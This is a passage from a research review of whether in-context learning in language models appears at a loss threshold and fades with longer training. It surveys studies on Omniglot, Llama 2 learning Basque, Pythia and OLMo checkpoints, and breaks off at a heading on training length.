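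The argument explains many jumps but not all. Wei and colleagues had found three tasks with free-form answers that showed a jump under every metric BIG-Bench provided, including some that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues note that modular arithmetic and several other tasks stay discontinuous when the metric changes. They also question the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used, which divides the total gain by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Under that score, results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would not count as emergent, despite the jump from 20 to 90. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two exams still jumped under continuous metrics.

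*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence from within training runs, where several continuous measures, including word length, jumped at the same time. That would be an odd coincidence if the scoring method alone caused the jumps.

### Why the metric doesn't explain the decline

Schaeffer and colleagues showed how a steady rise can look sudden. Their formula can't make a rise look like the fall seen when ICL fades, because p^L increases whenever p does. In the Omniglot tests, the answer is also a single label, so L is 1 and p^L equals p.

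A threshold still matters, because accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability. It can make a decline look faster than it is, or show it late. In the invented example with flipped labels, accuracy is still 100 per cent when a quarter of the weight has moved to stored associations, although the loss on those sequences is already 30 times as high. Accuracy then drops to zero by the time half the weight has moved.

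Over many test sequences, accuracy can also fall slightly while the average loss improves, if the network starts getting some answers narrowly wrong but becomes much less wrong on others. This can't explain a fall as large as the one in the small Omniglot network, whose score with flipped labels went from above 50 per cent to zero. A score of zero means that the network ranks the stored label above the context's label on every test sequence.

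The regression and Markov-chain experiments used no threshold. They measured ICL with a continuous metric, either squared error or cross-entropy on new tasks, and the error first fell and then rose.

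## Whether models with the same loss have the same in-context ability

In principle, two models with the same average loss can differ completely in in-context learning (ICL). In several large comparisons of language models, however, loss predicted few-shot performance very well, and better than model size or training time did. Most of the exceptions come from experiments that changed the training data.

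### A common threshold for three model sizes

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues made the fullest case that models with the same loss have the same abilities in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of text, with four parts English to one part Chinese. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 datasets, and put worked examples in the prompt for eight of them.

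The scores of all three models followed the same curves when plotted against the training loss. On eight datasets, including trivia and reading comprehension, the scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school maths problems in English and Chinese versions. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then they began to improve.

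Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each. Their results fell on the same curves, but none did clearly better than guessing on the four hard datasets. The evidence that the threshold is the same at every size therefore comes from three training runs.

The threshold remained with continuous metrics, although the Brier score could have obscured it because it improved even before the loss reached 2.2. That improvement was only towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent regardless of the question. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers but were not yet better at choosing the right ones.

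On this basis, Du and colleagues redefined an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. Their formula for performance, with guessing set to zero, is

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f increases as L falls. This can explain why abilities seemed to depend on model size. For a fixed amount of data, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, so the model passes the threshold when

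$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

If L∞ is 1.8, N₀ is one million and α is 0.125, a threshold of 2.2 nats corresponds to about 1.5 billion parameters.

The formula cannot describe an ability that fades, because f can only increase as the loss falls. In the Omniglot runs, ICL was strong at a moderate training loss and weak at a lower one, so no such function fits those runs.

The threshold of 2.2 also probably has little to do with ICL. The reading test RACE has nearly the same format as MMLU, with worked examples followed by a multiple-choice question. The models improved on RACE long before they improved on MMLU, so they could evidently use the format already. Du and colleagues suspect that the models improved later on MMLU because it is harder and requires much broader knowledge.

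### The same perplexity in small and large models

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, had already found a similar result for perplexity. They used checkpoints from six sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two examples in each prompt.

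Average accuracy depended on validation perplexity in nearly the same way at every model size. No other measure of progress gave such a consistent relationship. Larger models were more accurate after the same number of training tokens, while smaller ones were mostly more accurate for the same amount of computation. On six tasks chosen for their sudden improvement, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of 2.08 nats. This is close to the 2.2 nats of Du and colleagues, but the two teams used different text and tokenizers, so the similarity means little.

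The OPT models also made similar predictions for individual tokens when their perplexity was similar, though there were exceptions. Xia and colleagues generated text to which the smallest model assigned a much higher probability than the model with 30 billion parameters did. This text was grammatical but often made little sense. Models of different sizes got better at predicting such text early in training, but the larger ones later got worse at it, while the smallest did not. Models with the same perplexity can therefore assign different probabilities to unusual text, which tests for ICL often use.

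The average over 74 tasks also hides the scores on single tasks, which fluctuated considerably during training. Accuracy with two examples depends on both what a model learns from the examples and what it already knows, and it can't separate the two. The OPT results are good evidence that perplexity predicts average few-shot accuracy, but weaker evidence that it predicts ICL in the strict sense.

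### Two thresholds in a recall task

A toy task that stored knowledge can't solve avoids this problem. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences that mix pieces of several time series. Each series is a list of five-number vectors, and a fixed matrix specific to that series turns each vector into the next. Every piece starts with a label, which appears again when the same series resumes. The labels are reassigned at random in every sequence.

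When a series resumes, the network can predict the next vector only by looking up which series the label stood for. After that, it can identify the series from the vector it has just seen, without the label. Daniels and colleagues confirmed that the network handles the two cases differently by giving it the wrong label. Its prediction right after the label followed the wrong series, but its later predictions hardly changed.

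Using the label was harder than continuing a resumed series. Networks of four sizes learned to continue a series when the held-out loss (mean squared error) had fallen to a little over 0.1, and to use the label later, at about 0.065. Larger networks reached both points after fewer training examples but at about the same loss, except that in one test the smallest network learned to use the label at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

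The held-out loss in this experiment came from series absent from training, so it measured ICL on new tasks. This makes it a much better guide to ICL than the held-out loss in the Omniglot experiments, where the characters kept their usual labels. The training loss would have been misleading here too. Training drew on a fixed library of 40,000 series, and late in training the loss on new series rose while the loss on the library kept falling. In the largest network, the training loss dropped below the lowest loss a predictor could achieve without information about the library.

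Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap between neighbouring predictions in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public checkpoints. The prompt contained two translations from English into Spanish, with the languages labelled only "X" and "Y". The model's success on the first token of a new translation jumped at around 50,000 training steps. Its success on the second token was higher before the jump and improved more gradually. When the labels were "English" and "Spanish", the first token was no harder than the second. Evidently the model had been able to translate for some time before the jump, but could not yet infer from the examples that the task was translation. The test used only 100 prompts per checkpoint, but the jump was large.

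### Why low loss requires the use of context

There is a mathematical reason to expect loss and ICL to go together. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, start from the total loss over a sequence, which is the sum of the average losses at each position:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell, \qquad c_\ell \ge h_\ell$$

Let c_ℓ be the network's average loss at position ℓ, and h_ℓ the uncertainty that remains there for a perfect predictor given all the preceding text. If the total loss is as low as possible, c_ℓ must equal h_ℓ at every position. In text whose statistics are the same at every position, extra context never increases the remaining uncertainty. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts later tokens at least as well as earlier ones, and better wherever the extra context is informative. Olsson and colleagues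 measure ICL as this improvement at later positions. The argument applies to any type of network.

The result is exact only at the lowest possible loss. At higher losses, the formula only loosely limits the error at any one position. If the average loss over 1,000 tokens is 0.01 nats above the minimum, the total is 10 nats above it, and nearly all of that excess could fall on a single token.

The best use of the context also depends on the rest of the training data. Riechers and colleagues illustrate this with networks trained on tosses of several biased coins. Suppose three coins, equally common in training, land heads 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the time. When the network is given tosses of the fair coin, its expected loss on the first toss is 0.693 nats. After one toss, the best prediction gives the same side a probability of 0.583, because a coin biased towards that side is now more likely.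 This raises the expected loss for the fair coin to 0.707, and the loss falls again only after more tosses. A network trained only on the fair coin would have a loss of 0.693 throughout. Both networks predict as well as possible for their own training data, but only the first uses earlier tosses to change its predictions.

Riechers and colleagues limit their claim to sequences like those in training, so it doesn't cover which label a network trained on the Omniglot task would give when the labels are reassigned.

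### Different training text

All the models that share a curve in these comparisons also share their training data, or at least its mixture. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) tested how much this matters by comparing each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints.

The two losses followed a curve of the form

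$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where the two E terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data can reach, and K and κ come from fitting the curve. Training on a different collection of text shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly. Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings had little or no effect. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a type of network without attention, made only a small difference. Because these tests gave no examples in the prompt, they show that the data determines what a given loss means for test questions in general, but they don't measure ICL.

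In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3, on text from different sources and measured their few-shot performance. The versions below all had 1.3 billion parameters, the same vocabulary and the same number of training steps. The researchers measured perplexity on a shared validation set with text from seven sources.

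| Training text | Perplexity | Film reviews (accuracy) | Question answering (F1) | News topics (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 120 | 84.6 | 73.5 | 59.6 |
| Blogs | 152 | 83.5 | 69.3 | 60.7 |
| Online communities | 171 | 57.8 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Modu, five public datasets | 226 | 69.9 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| Always the most common answer | | 50.4 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. The model trained on online communities had a much lower perplexity than the one trained on Modu, but did far worse on all three tests. It also did worse with 70 examples than with none, as its accuracy on film reviews dropped from 69.4 to 57.8 per cent and its F1 score on news topics dropped from 38.1 to 11.0. Its problem was therefore the examples themselves rather than a lack of knowledge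 about the tasks.

Combining sources could produce an ability that neither gave alone. In question answering, a model trained on a question-and-answer site scored 19.0 and one trained on encyclopedias scored 11.9, while a model trained on both scored 61.0. The combined model also had lower perplexity than the other two, but its perplexity was higher than that of the model trained on blogs and close to that of the model trained on online communities.

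Xia and colleagues objected that this study covered only four tasks and few checkpoints. A model's perplexity on the shared validation set is also a poor proxy for its training loss, because kinds of text it never saw in training raise its perplexity. But the gaps are too large to be noise. They also don't contradict the OPT results, because perplexity and few-shot performance improved together when Shin and colleagues followed a single model through training.

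### The same loss on the same data

Models trained on identical data can reach the same loss and still differ in in-context ability. The most direct example is *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which trained transformers on documents from a mixture of five random processes and tested them on prompts that strung together short examples from one of those processes. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers both reached a validation loss of 1.33, and their accuracy on the test prompts was 81.2 and 84.7 per cent respectively, though this difference is smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

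A recurrent network is a better example. It reached 95.8 per cent accuracy despite a slightly higher loss of 1.35, and it also had the best accuracy with the two larger vocabularies tested. This may be because recurrent networks closely resemble the processes that generated the text. On Omniglot, however, recurrent networks were at a disadvantage and never showed ICL. The small effect of architecture on ordinary text may therefore not hold for every kind of data.

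Liu, Xie and colleagues (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, 2022) also found differences between models with the same architecture and nearly the same loss. They trained transformers to fill in hidden words in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. A model trained normally reached a loss of 3.204, and one trained with an extra objective designed to worsen performance on later tasks reached 3.206. On a task about sentence structure, a simple classifier using the models' internal vectors was right 89.9 per cent of the time with the normal model and 83.1 per cent with the other.

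Larger models also did better than smaller ones at the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off. Liu and colleagues attribute this to random noise in gradient descent, which keeps moving the weights towards flatter regions, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss.

Two things limit what this implies for ICL. The classifier was trained on the models' internal vectors, which can differ even when two models make identical predictions, while ICL depends only on the predictions. Du and colleagues also point out that large language models are usually far from their lowest possible loss. Even so, training can keep changing a model in important ways after the loss levels off, and in these experiments the change was for the better.

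### Llama 2 learns Basque

A real language model lost much of its ICL while its perplexity improved greatly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Meta's Llama 2 7B, which had seen almost no Basque, for another 10,000 steps to teach it the language, a process called continued pretraining. One run used only Basque text, while the other included English as 20 per cent of the tokens.

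They built a test called Copain to measure ICL separately from knowledge of Basque. Each prompt shows a few short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one item from the list, and then a new list. For example, after "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", the model should pick the largest number in the new list. Other tasks ask for the smallest or middle number, the only even or odd one, or the letter that comes first or last in the alphabet. The prompts contain no instructions, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples. A model that picked items at random would score about 31 per cent.

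The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows, with exam accuracy averaged over four sets of multiple-choice questions in Basque:

| Training | Basque perplexity | Copain | Basque exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.64 | 44.7% | 27.4% |
| Basque with 20% English | 3.35 | 43.4% | 34.1% |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 20.1% | 28.9% |

The run without English learned to predict Basque almost as well, but its Copain score fell below chance. It also improved very little on the exams, which give the model worked examples before each question.

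The perplexities of 3.35 and 3.58 are not quite equal. They differ by 0.07 nats, and one could suspect that this small gap matters. The results for other models and languages largely rule that out:

| Model and language | Perplexity with / without English | Copain with / without | Exams with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 / 2.79 | 47.8% / 29.4% | 42.5% / 35.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 / 1.48 | 50.2% / 43.6% | 49.4% / 46.0% |
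| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 / 1.82 | 42.0% / 41.2% | 55.8% / 54.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 / 2.12 | 32.6% / 23.8% | 34.3% / 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 / 3.05 | 30.8% / 27.3% | 30.8% / 26.9% |

Llama 2 13B is the clearest case, because the run without English had lower perplexity but lost far more in-context learning ability. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were already much better at Basque before the extra training, so the new text was less of a change for them, and leaving out English did less harm. Including English did not fully prevent the loss, since in Arabic and Indonesian the Copain score still fell from 44.7 per cent to about chance.

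### Damage in the first steps

In the Basque-only run, Llama 2 7B lost its ICL ability within the first few steps. Its Copain score dropped to nearly zero and recovered only partly over the rest of the run. In the run with English, the score declined slightly over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed about the same. The perplexity curves of the two runs looked very similar throughout.

Exam accuracy showed a clear difference between the runs only at around step 3,000, long after the damage. It rose by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 in the run with English, but never rose substantially in the other run. The probabilities of the answers showed the problem earlier. Without English, the perplexity of both right and wrong answers jumped in the first few steps, and the gap between them stayed small.

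Elhady and colleagues traced the collapse to a sudden shift in the weights. After 100 steps, the weights in the Basque-only run had moved seven times as far from their starting values as those in the mixed run, and after 1,000 steps they had moved 15 times as far. The Basque-only run's weights moved further in the first ten steps than the mixed run's weights did in all 10,000.

If English only serves to soften the change of data, the model should need it only at the start. The team tested this by including English in the first 1,000 steps and leaving it out afterwards. They also tried training on Basque alone while holding the weights back. After each step, they replaced the new weights θ′ with a weighted average:

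$$\theta_t = 0.92\,\theta_{t-1} + 0.08\,\theta'_t$$

The next table compares these two remedies with two other ways of limiting how much the weights change, again for Llama 2 7B and Basque. One of the other two is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones.

| Method | Perplexity | Copain | Exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| English in the first 10% of steps | 3.08 | 42.9% | 35.1% |
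| Basque only, weight averaging | 2.98 | 42.7% | 34.9% |
| Basque only, LoRA | 3.68 | 39.6% | 28.0% |
| Basque only, a tenth of the learning rate | 8.29 | 29.4% | 27.4% |

Both remedies worked about as well as including English throughout. They also worked well for Llama 2 13B, although weight averaging left its Copain score about 5 points lower than including English did. LoRA preserved most of the in-context learning ability but barely improved the exam results.

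The success of early English is more convincing than that of averaging. As written, the averaging formula only shrinks every update to 8 per cent of its size, which should be almost the same as training with a tenth of the learning rate, yet training that way failed badly. Those lower-learning-rate tests were preliminary and may have differed in some other way, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, it is unclear why averaging worked.

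Early English also shows that a model's loss and current training data aren't enough to determine its in-context ability. For the last 9,000 steps, that run trained on Basque alone, just like the run that lost its ICL. Both ended with a low perplexity on Basque, but Early English scored 42.9 per cent on Copain and the other run scored 20.1, a difference that goes back to the first 1,000 steps.

### Forgetting and fading

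The collapse in Llama 2 is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new data loses abilities it learned from old data. This differs from transience, in which ICL fades while the data stays the same.

In the Omniglot runs, ICL faded over millions of steps and generally kept declining. In Llama 2, ICL collapsed within a few steps of a change in language and then began to recover. The recovery suggests that using context also helps to predict Basque, as one would expect of any natural language. There is no sign that a memorising strategy had replaced ICL.

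The Basque experiment is therefore strong evidence that a language model can lose much of its ICL ability without this showing in its perplexity, but it is not evidence that longer training alone makes ICL fade.

### When a loss threshold holds

A loss threshold is most reliable for models of similar design that have trained on the same mixture of data from the start, with the same tokenizer, and its value applies only to that setup. Du and colleagues note that losses on different corpora are not comparable, and suggest testing all models on a common validation set, with a correction for vocabulary size. This would make the losses comparable, but it wouldn't ensure that the models share a threshold. Shin and colleagues used a common vocabulary and validation set, and still found that a model with lower perplexity could be far worse at learning from examples.

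The ability must also help the model predict the training data, and no other strategy can be able to replace it. Broad few-shot accuracy in language models seems to meet this condition, at least over the range of losses tested so far. Following reassigned labels in the Omniglot task does not meet it, because the model can predict the training sequences just as well from stored labels. For less common abilities, a loss threshold can at best give the probability that a model has the ability, since runs that differ only in their random seed can acquire it at very different times.

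Even where a threshold holds, it shows only that models tend to have gained the ability by the time they reach that loss. To find out whether they keep it as the loss falls further, researchers need to test the ability itself repeatedly.

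## Whether in-context learning fades in language models

The clearest evidence that in-context learning (ICL) fades in language models is for one narrow skill, handling tokens that never occurred in training. Broader abilities have mostly grown over the trillions of training tokens for which researchers have tracked them, although some collapse and recover between neighbouring checkpoints.

To show a fade like the one in the Omniglot runs, a study needs several checkpoints from a single training run with the same data mix throughout. It also needs a test that the model can't pass with stored knowledge, because growing knowledge could otherwise hide a loss of ICL. The decline must last and be larger than the usual variation between checkpoints.

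### Tokens the model has never seen

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tested whether in-context learning fades in BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. They used the MultiBERTs, a set of repeated BERT training runs, and gave them sentences like "the gluck is wug", in which position alone shows that the first new word is a noun and the second an adjective. They represented each new word with a random vector. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to distinguish ordinary nouns from adjectives, and applied it to the new words. Averaged over three seeds, the probe's accuracy on the new words peaked early in BERT's training and dropped to chance by the end.

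They also put ordinary words in the wrong places, as in "The happy is dog". As training went on, the probe's output depended increasingly on a word's usual class rather than its position.

These results don't prove that the model had stopped using position, because Anand and colleagues trained a new probe for every checkpoint. Once the vector for "dog" itself encodes that it is a noun, a probe trained on ordinary words can rely on that instead of on what the model computes from the sentence. Such a probe would fail on random vectors even if the model still used position.

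Their test on Pythia-1.4B avoids this problem because it uses the model's own predictions. The prompt states that all X are Y and all Y are Z, and the model must complete "Therefore, all X are". The score compares the probability of Z, the right answer, with that of Y. When X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, the score rose to nearly 100 per cent during training. When an untrained token replaced X, the score rose early and then fell below 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

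A score below chance means the model preferred Y. An induction head would also copy Y, because Y followed the earlier "All X are". So the model may still have recognised the unseen token and copied what came after it, but failed to take the second step to Z. If so, it had lost less of its in-context learning than the score suggests.

The practical effect is probably small, since tokenizers split most new words into familiar pieces. In-context learning shows no sign of fading for tokens that are merely rare. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia models ten random tokens followed by an eleventh, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first ten again, and tested whether the models could supply the eleventh. Stored knowledge does not help with random tokens, yet all the models with at least 410 million parameters got more than 98 per cent right when the tokens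 were common words.

The models were worse at copying rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated a token's rarity from its position in the tokenizer's list, which roughly follows frequency. When copying first appeared, at around step 1,000, the correlation between rarity and failure was about 0.95. It fell to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If the models had been losing the ability to copy rare tokens while keeping it for common ones, the correlation should have risen again. But copying never became fully independent of what the weights had stored about each token, even in the 12-billion-parameter model.

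### A new mechanism for the same ability

The circuit behind an ability can change without the ability fading. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples show. To find function vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then inserted this average while the model processed a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer.

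In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as they began to encode tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found no function vector heads that became induction heads. Meanwhile, accuracy with ten examples in the prompt kept rising.

Tracking only the induction scores of those heads would have shown a decline that could be mistaken for fading ICL. The apparent importance of induction heads also depends on the test. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that did not also encode tasks hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads hurt it badly. Induction heads mattered more for the ICL score of Olsson and colleagues, which compares the loss on early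 and late tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt consider the possibility that the heads still perform induction alongside their newer function, and that their induction scores fall because their attention now serves several purposes. Few-shot accuracy on natural-language tasks depends on stored knowledge as well as in-context learning, so its rise provides weaker evidence against a fade than a test with random tokens would.

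Niu and colleagues saw a similar change inside Pythia-12B. They split its final residual stream into 5,120 directions and counted how many were each enough to identify the answer. The count peaked around step 20,000 and then declined, though not to zero. Even so, the model's accuracy at translating single words from examples improved late into training.

### Abilities that stay or are still growing

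Baherwani and colleagues studied when abilities appear in ten seeds of each small Pythia model, and they report that no model lost an ability once it had it. This would be direct evidence against fading, but they mention it in a single sentence and don't say how they checked it. They needed to assume this because they searched for the moment of emergence by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints, which takes about eight tests instead of 154.

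Their definition also counts an ability as present only if the model has it at the last checkpoint. A run that gained an ability and then permanently lost it would be counted as never having had it, unless the unexplained check covered such runs. The models had at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were simple, such as repeating a string or continuing a numbered list. The result makes it unlikely that basic copying fades in small models, but it is little evidence about whether harder abilities fade.

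Basic copying also lasts in larger models that have trained for much longer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested two OLMo-2 models. At every checkpoint tested, from 21 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, both could copy a label that occurred twice in the prompt. By 630 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model had also learned to find the right label when it occurred only once, and it could still do so at 3.9 trillion. The 1-billion-parameter model never learned this. The tests used 30 prompts of each kind and no more than six checkpoints per model, so they could have missed a period when a model temporarily lost either ability.

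More demanding uses of context appear much later. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a small invented grammar in each prompt. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending "or" to a word, "one" adds "um" and "many" adds "nak". The prompt shows "big one zud" as "zud-or-um" and asks for "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change in every prompt, so a model can't have memorised them.

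OLMo-2 7B acquired the parts of this skill in the following order:

| Ability | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeating the new word | 11 billion |
| Giving the ending for the first property alone | 76 billion |
| Writing combinations that the prompt shows | 224 billion |
| Giving the ending for the second property alone | 338 billion |
| Choosing the missing combination from four options, above chance | 1.5 trillion |
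| Writing the missing combination in at least 15 per cent of cases | 3.6 trillion |

Yang and colleagues estimated the dates by fitting curves to the scores. With a second set of prompts, scores rose above chance at 1.8 trillion tokens instead. Even so, more training helped this kind of ICL, since a model that stopped training at 1 trillion tokens would not have gained the last two abilities.

Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, OLMo-2 7B's answer came to depend more on the requested property than on the nearest example. OLMo-2 13B made the same switch early but briefly reversed it, and an older OLMo model switched back and forth repeatedly. Of the 17 training runs the team followed, ten ended below chance at choosing the missing combination, which means many models never gained an ability that could fade.

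### Collapse and recovery

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found much larger reversals in OLMo 3 and in Apertus, another openly released family. On eight sets of texts with swapped labels, the models repeatedly switched between following the swap and giving the usual label throughout training. On long film reviews, the smaller models mostly gave the usual label, while the larger ones often followed the swap in the prompt.

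The largest swing came in a different test. The prompt contains simple sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. OLMo 3 32B got 81 per cent of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The wrong answer continues the sequence, which is also a pattern in the prompt, so the model had switched from one way of using the context to another rather than falling back on stored answers.

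Chance variation in the test can hardly explain a drop from 81 per cent to zero on nearly 500 sums. The swings remained when Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, while the models' scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. One more training step barely changed the behaviour, so the swings did not come from saving checkpoints just after an unlucky update. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

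This differs from the transience seen in Omniglot, because ICL came back, and larger models that had trained for longer used it more often. But the swings could easily mislead researchers who test only a few checkpoints. If their last checkpoint fell at 2.19 trillion tokens, they would report that the ability had disappeared, and if they skipped that checkpoint, they would report no change.

A collapse on one test is also weak evidence of a collapse on others. Across checkpoints, scores on two sets of film reviews with swapped labels correlated at only 0.43, and scores on film reviews were almost unrelated to scores on topic labels.

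Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevail. They tested this by training an intermediate checkpoint further on text from stretches of the original run that had favoured one behaviour or the other. Each selection made the model show the intended behaviour more steadily, while with randomly chosen text it continued to fluctuate. The experiment was preliminary and used only the test with running answers, but it suggests that the order of the training data matters even when developers have shuffled it.

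### When a later checkpoint is worse

Long training can also harm a model in ways that appear only when developers train it further for a particular use. Wen and colleagues took OLMo 3 32B checkpoints from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens and gave both the same extra training in mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 per cent. After general training that included some safety data, the earlier checkpoint did better against attacks that supply the beginning of the model's answer, scoring 53 per cent to the later one's 21 per cent. The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than the final checkpoint of the run.

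These scores measure how a checkpoint responds to more training, not ICL. The team chose the two checkpoints because one had scored consistently high on its tests and the other consistently low. The comparison therefore shows that a later checkpoint can be a worse starting point, but not that models generally get worse with training.

The developers had trained all the models in this study on 9 to 90 times the optimal amount of data. Overtraining on that scale evidently doesn't permanently eliminate ICL, at least in these models.

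### Why text may delay the fade

The most convincing reason to expect in-context learning (ICL) to persist in language models is that predicting text always requires context. A novel introduces characters whose roles can't be inferred from their names, and a computer program defines its own variables. Stored associations can't predict these, so training keeps rewarding ICL. In the standard Omniglot task, by contrast, stored associations were eventually enough for every prediction.

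Anand and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be in a small model trained on artificial sentences. Some words could be either a noun or an adjective, as "green" can in English. When half the words were ambiguous, the model used the context even for unambiguous words. When only 1 per cent were ambiguous, it memorised nearly all the others, and when none were, it never learned to use the context.

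A small share of the training text can also determine how a language model uses its context. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, after replacing 3 per cent of the text with documents that define invented endings and then use them. Within 50 million tokens, the model had almost stopped copying the nearest example. Its loss on general text changed by less than 0.001. However, the documents had the same format as the test, and similar training did not improve other models on different tests of combining rules.

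The large number of rare words is a weaker reason than it seems to expect in-context learning to last in language models. In the Omniglot experiments, adding characters delayed the fade because each one appeared less often. But a word that makes up one in ten million tokens still occurs 1.5 million times in 15 trillion tokens, more often than each Omniglot character served as the query in 50 million steps. Particular combinations do stay rare in text, such as which name belongs to which person in one story.

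Skewed frequencies can help or hurt in-context learning. In Omniglot, with an exponent of 1, close to that of natural language, in-context learning peaked late and declined gently. In the artificial sentences of Anand and colleagues, moderate skew led the model to memorise common words and use the context for rare ones. With an exponent of 1.5 and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the model eventually failed completely on the rarest words, because it had seen them too few times to process them like other words. It did better with a vocabulary of 1,000.

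Text also contains a vast range of tasks, and most passages occur only once or a few times. If the results on Markov chains carry over, a model may never have the capacity to memorise all the tasks, and ICL would then last however long training continued. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text, so we can't tell whether a real model could memorise them all.

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights that developers routinely use for language models, is another candidate, since it was the only thing that seemed to stop the fade in the 2023 Omniglot runs. But it doesn't protect every form of ICL, because when Anand and colleagues increased it tenfold, their small model still lost the ability to handle unseen words.

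### Trends in both directions

Developers now train models on much longer contexts, which probably makes in-context learning less likely to fade. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, argue that a model has less need to store information in its weights if the context usually contains it. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. When more of these documents came from the same subject as the question, the model later did better with helpful documents but worse with misleading ones or none.

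Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of books, cut into stretches of different lengths. Accuracy on short questions was highest with stretches of about 2,000 tokens and fell with longer ones. Training on long contexts thus seems to make models rely more on the context and use stored knowledge somewhat less well, the reverse of what happened in the Omniglot experiments. However, they compared separately trained models and did not track how ICL changed during training.

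Other trends could make ICL more likely to fade. If developers run short of new text and repeat what they have, a model gets more chances to memorise it. Narrower training data would have a similar effect by reducing the number of tasks. Both predictions come from the small experiments. None of these studies varied repetition, the range of tasks or weight decay in a model trained on ordinary text and then tracked its ICL over a long training run.

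The tests with swapped labels cover only one training run of each of four models, so we also don't know whether another seed would show the same collapses, or any lasting decline. The test with unseen tokens has been run only on BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia, which are much older and smaller than current models. Outsiders can't run such tests on the leading commercial models because the companies don't release checkpoints from during training.

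## Choosing how long to train and what to monitor

Before training starts, developers largely decide how long to train a language model, using formulas that predict the loss from model size and the amount of data. These formulas do not include in-context learning (ICL).

### From compute-optimal training to overtraining

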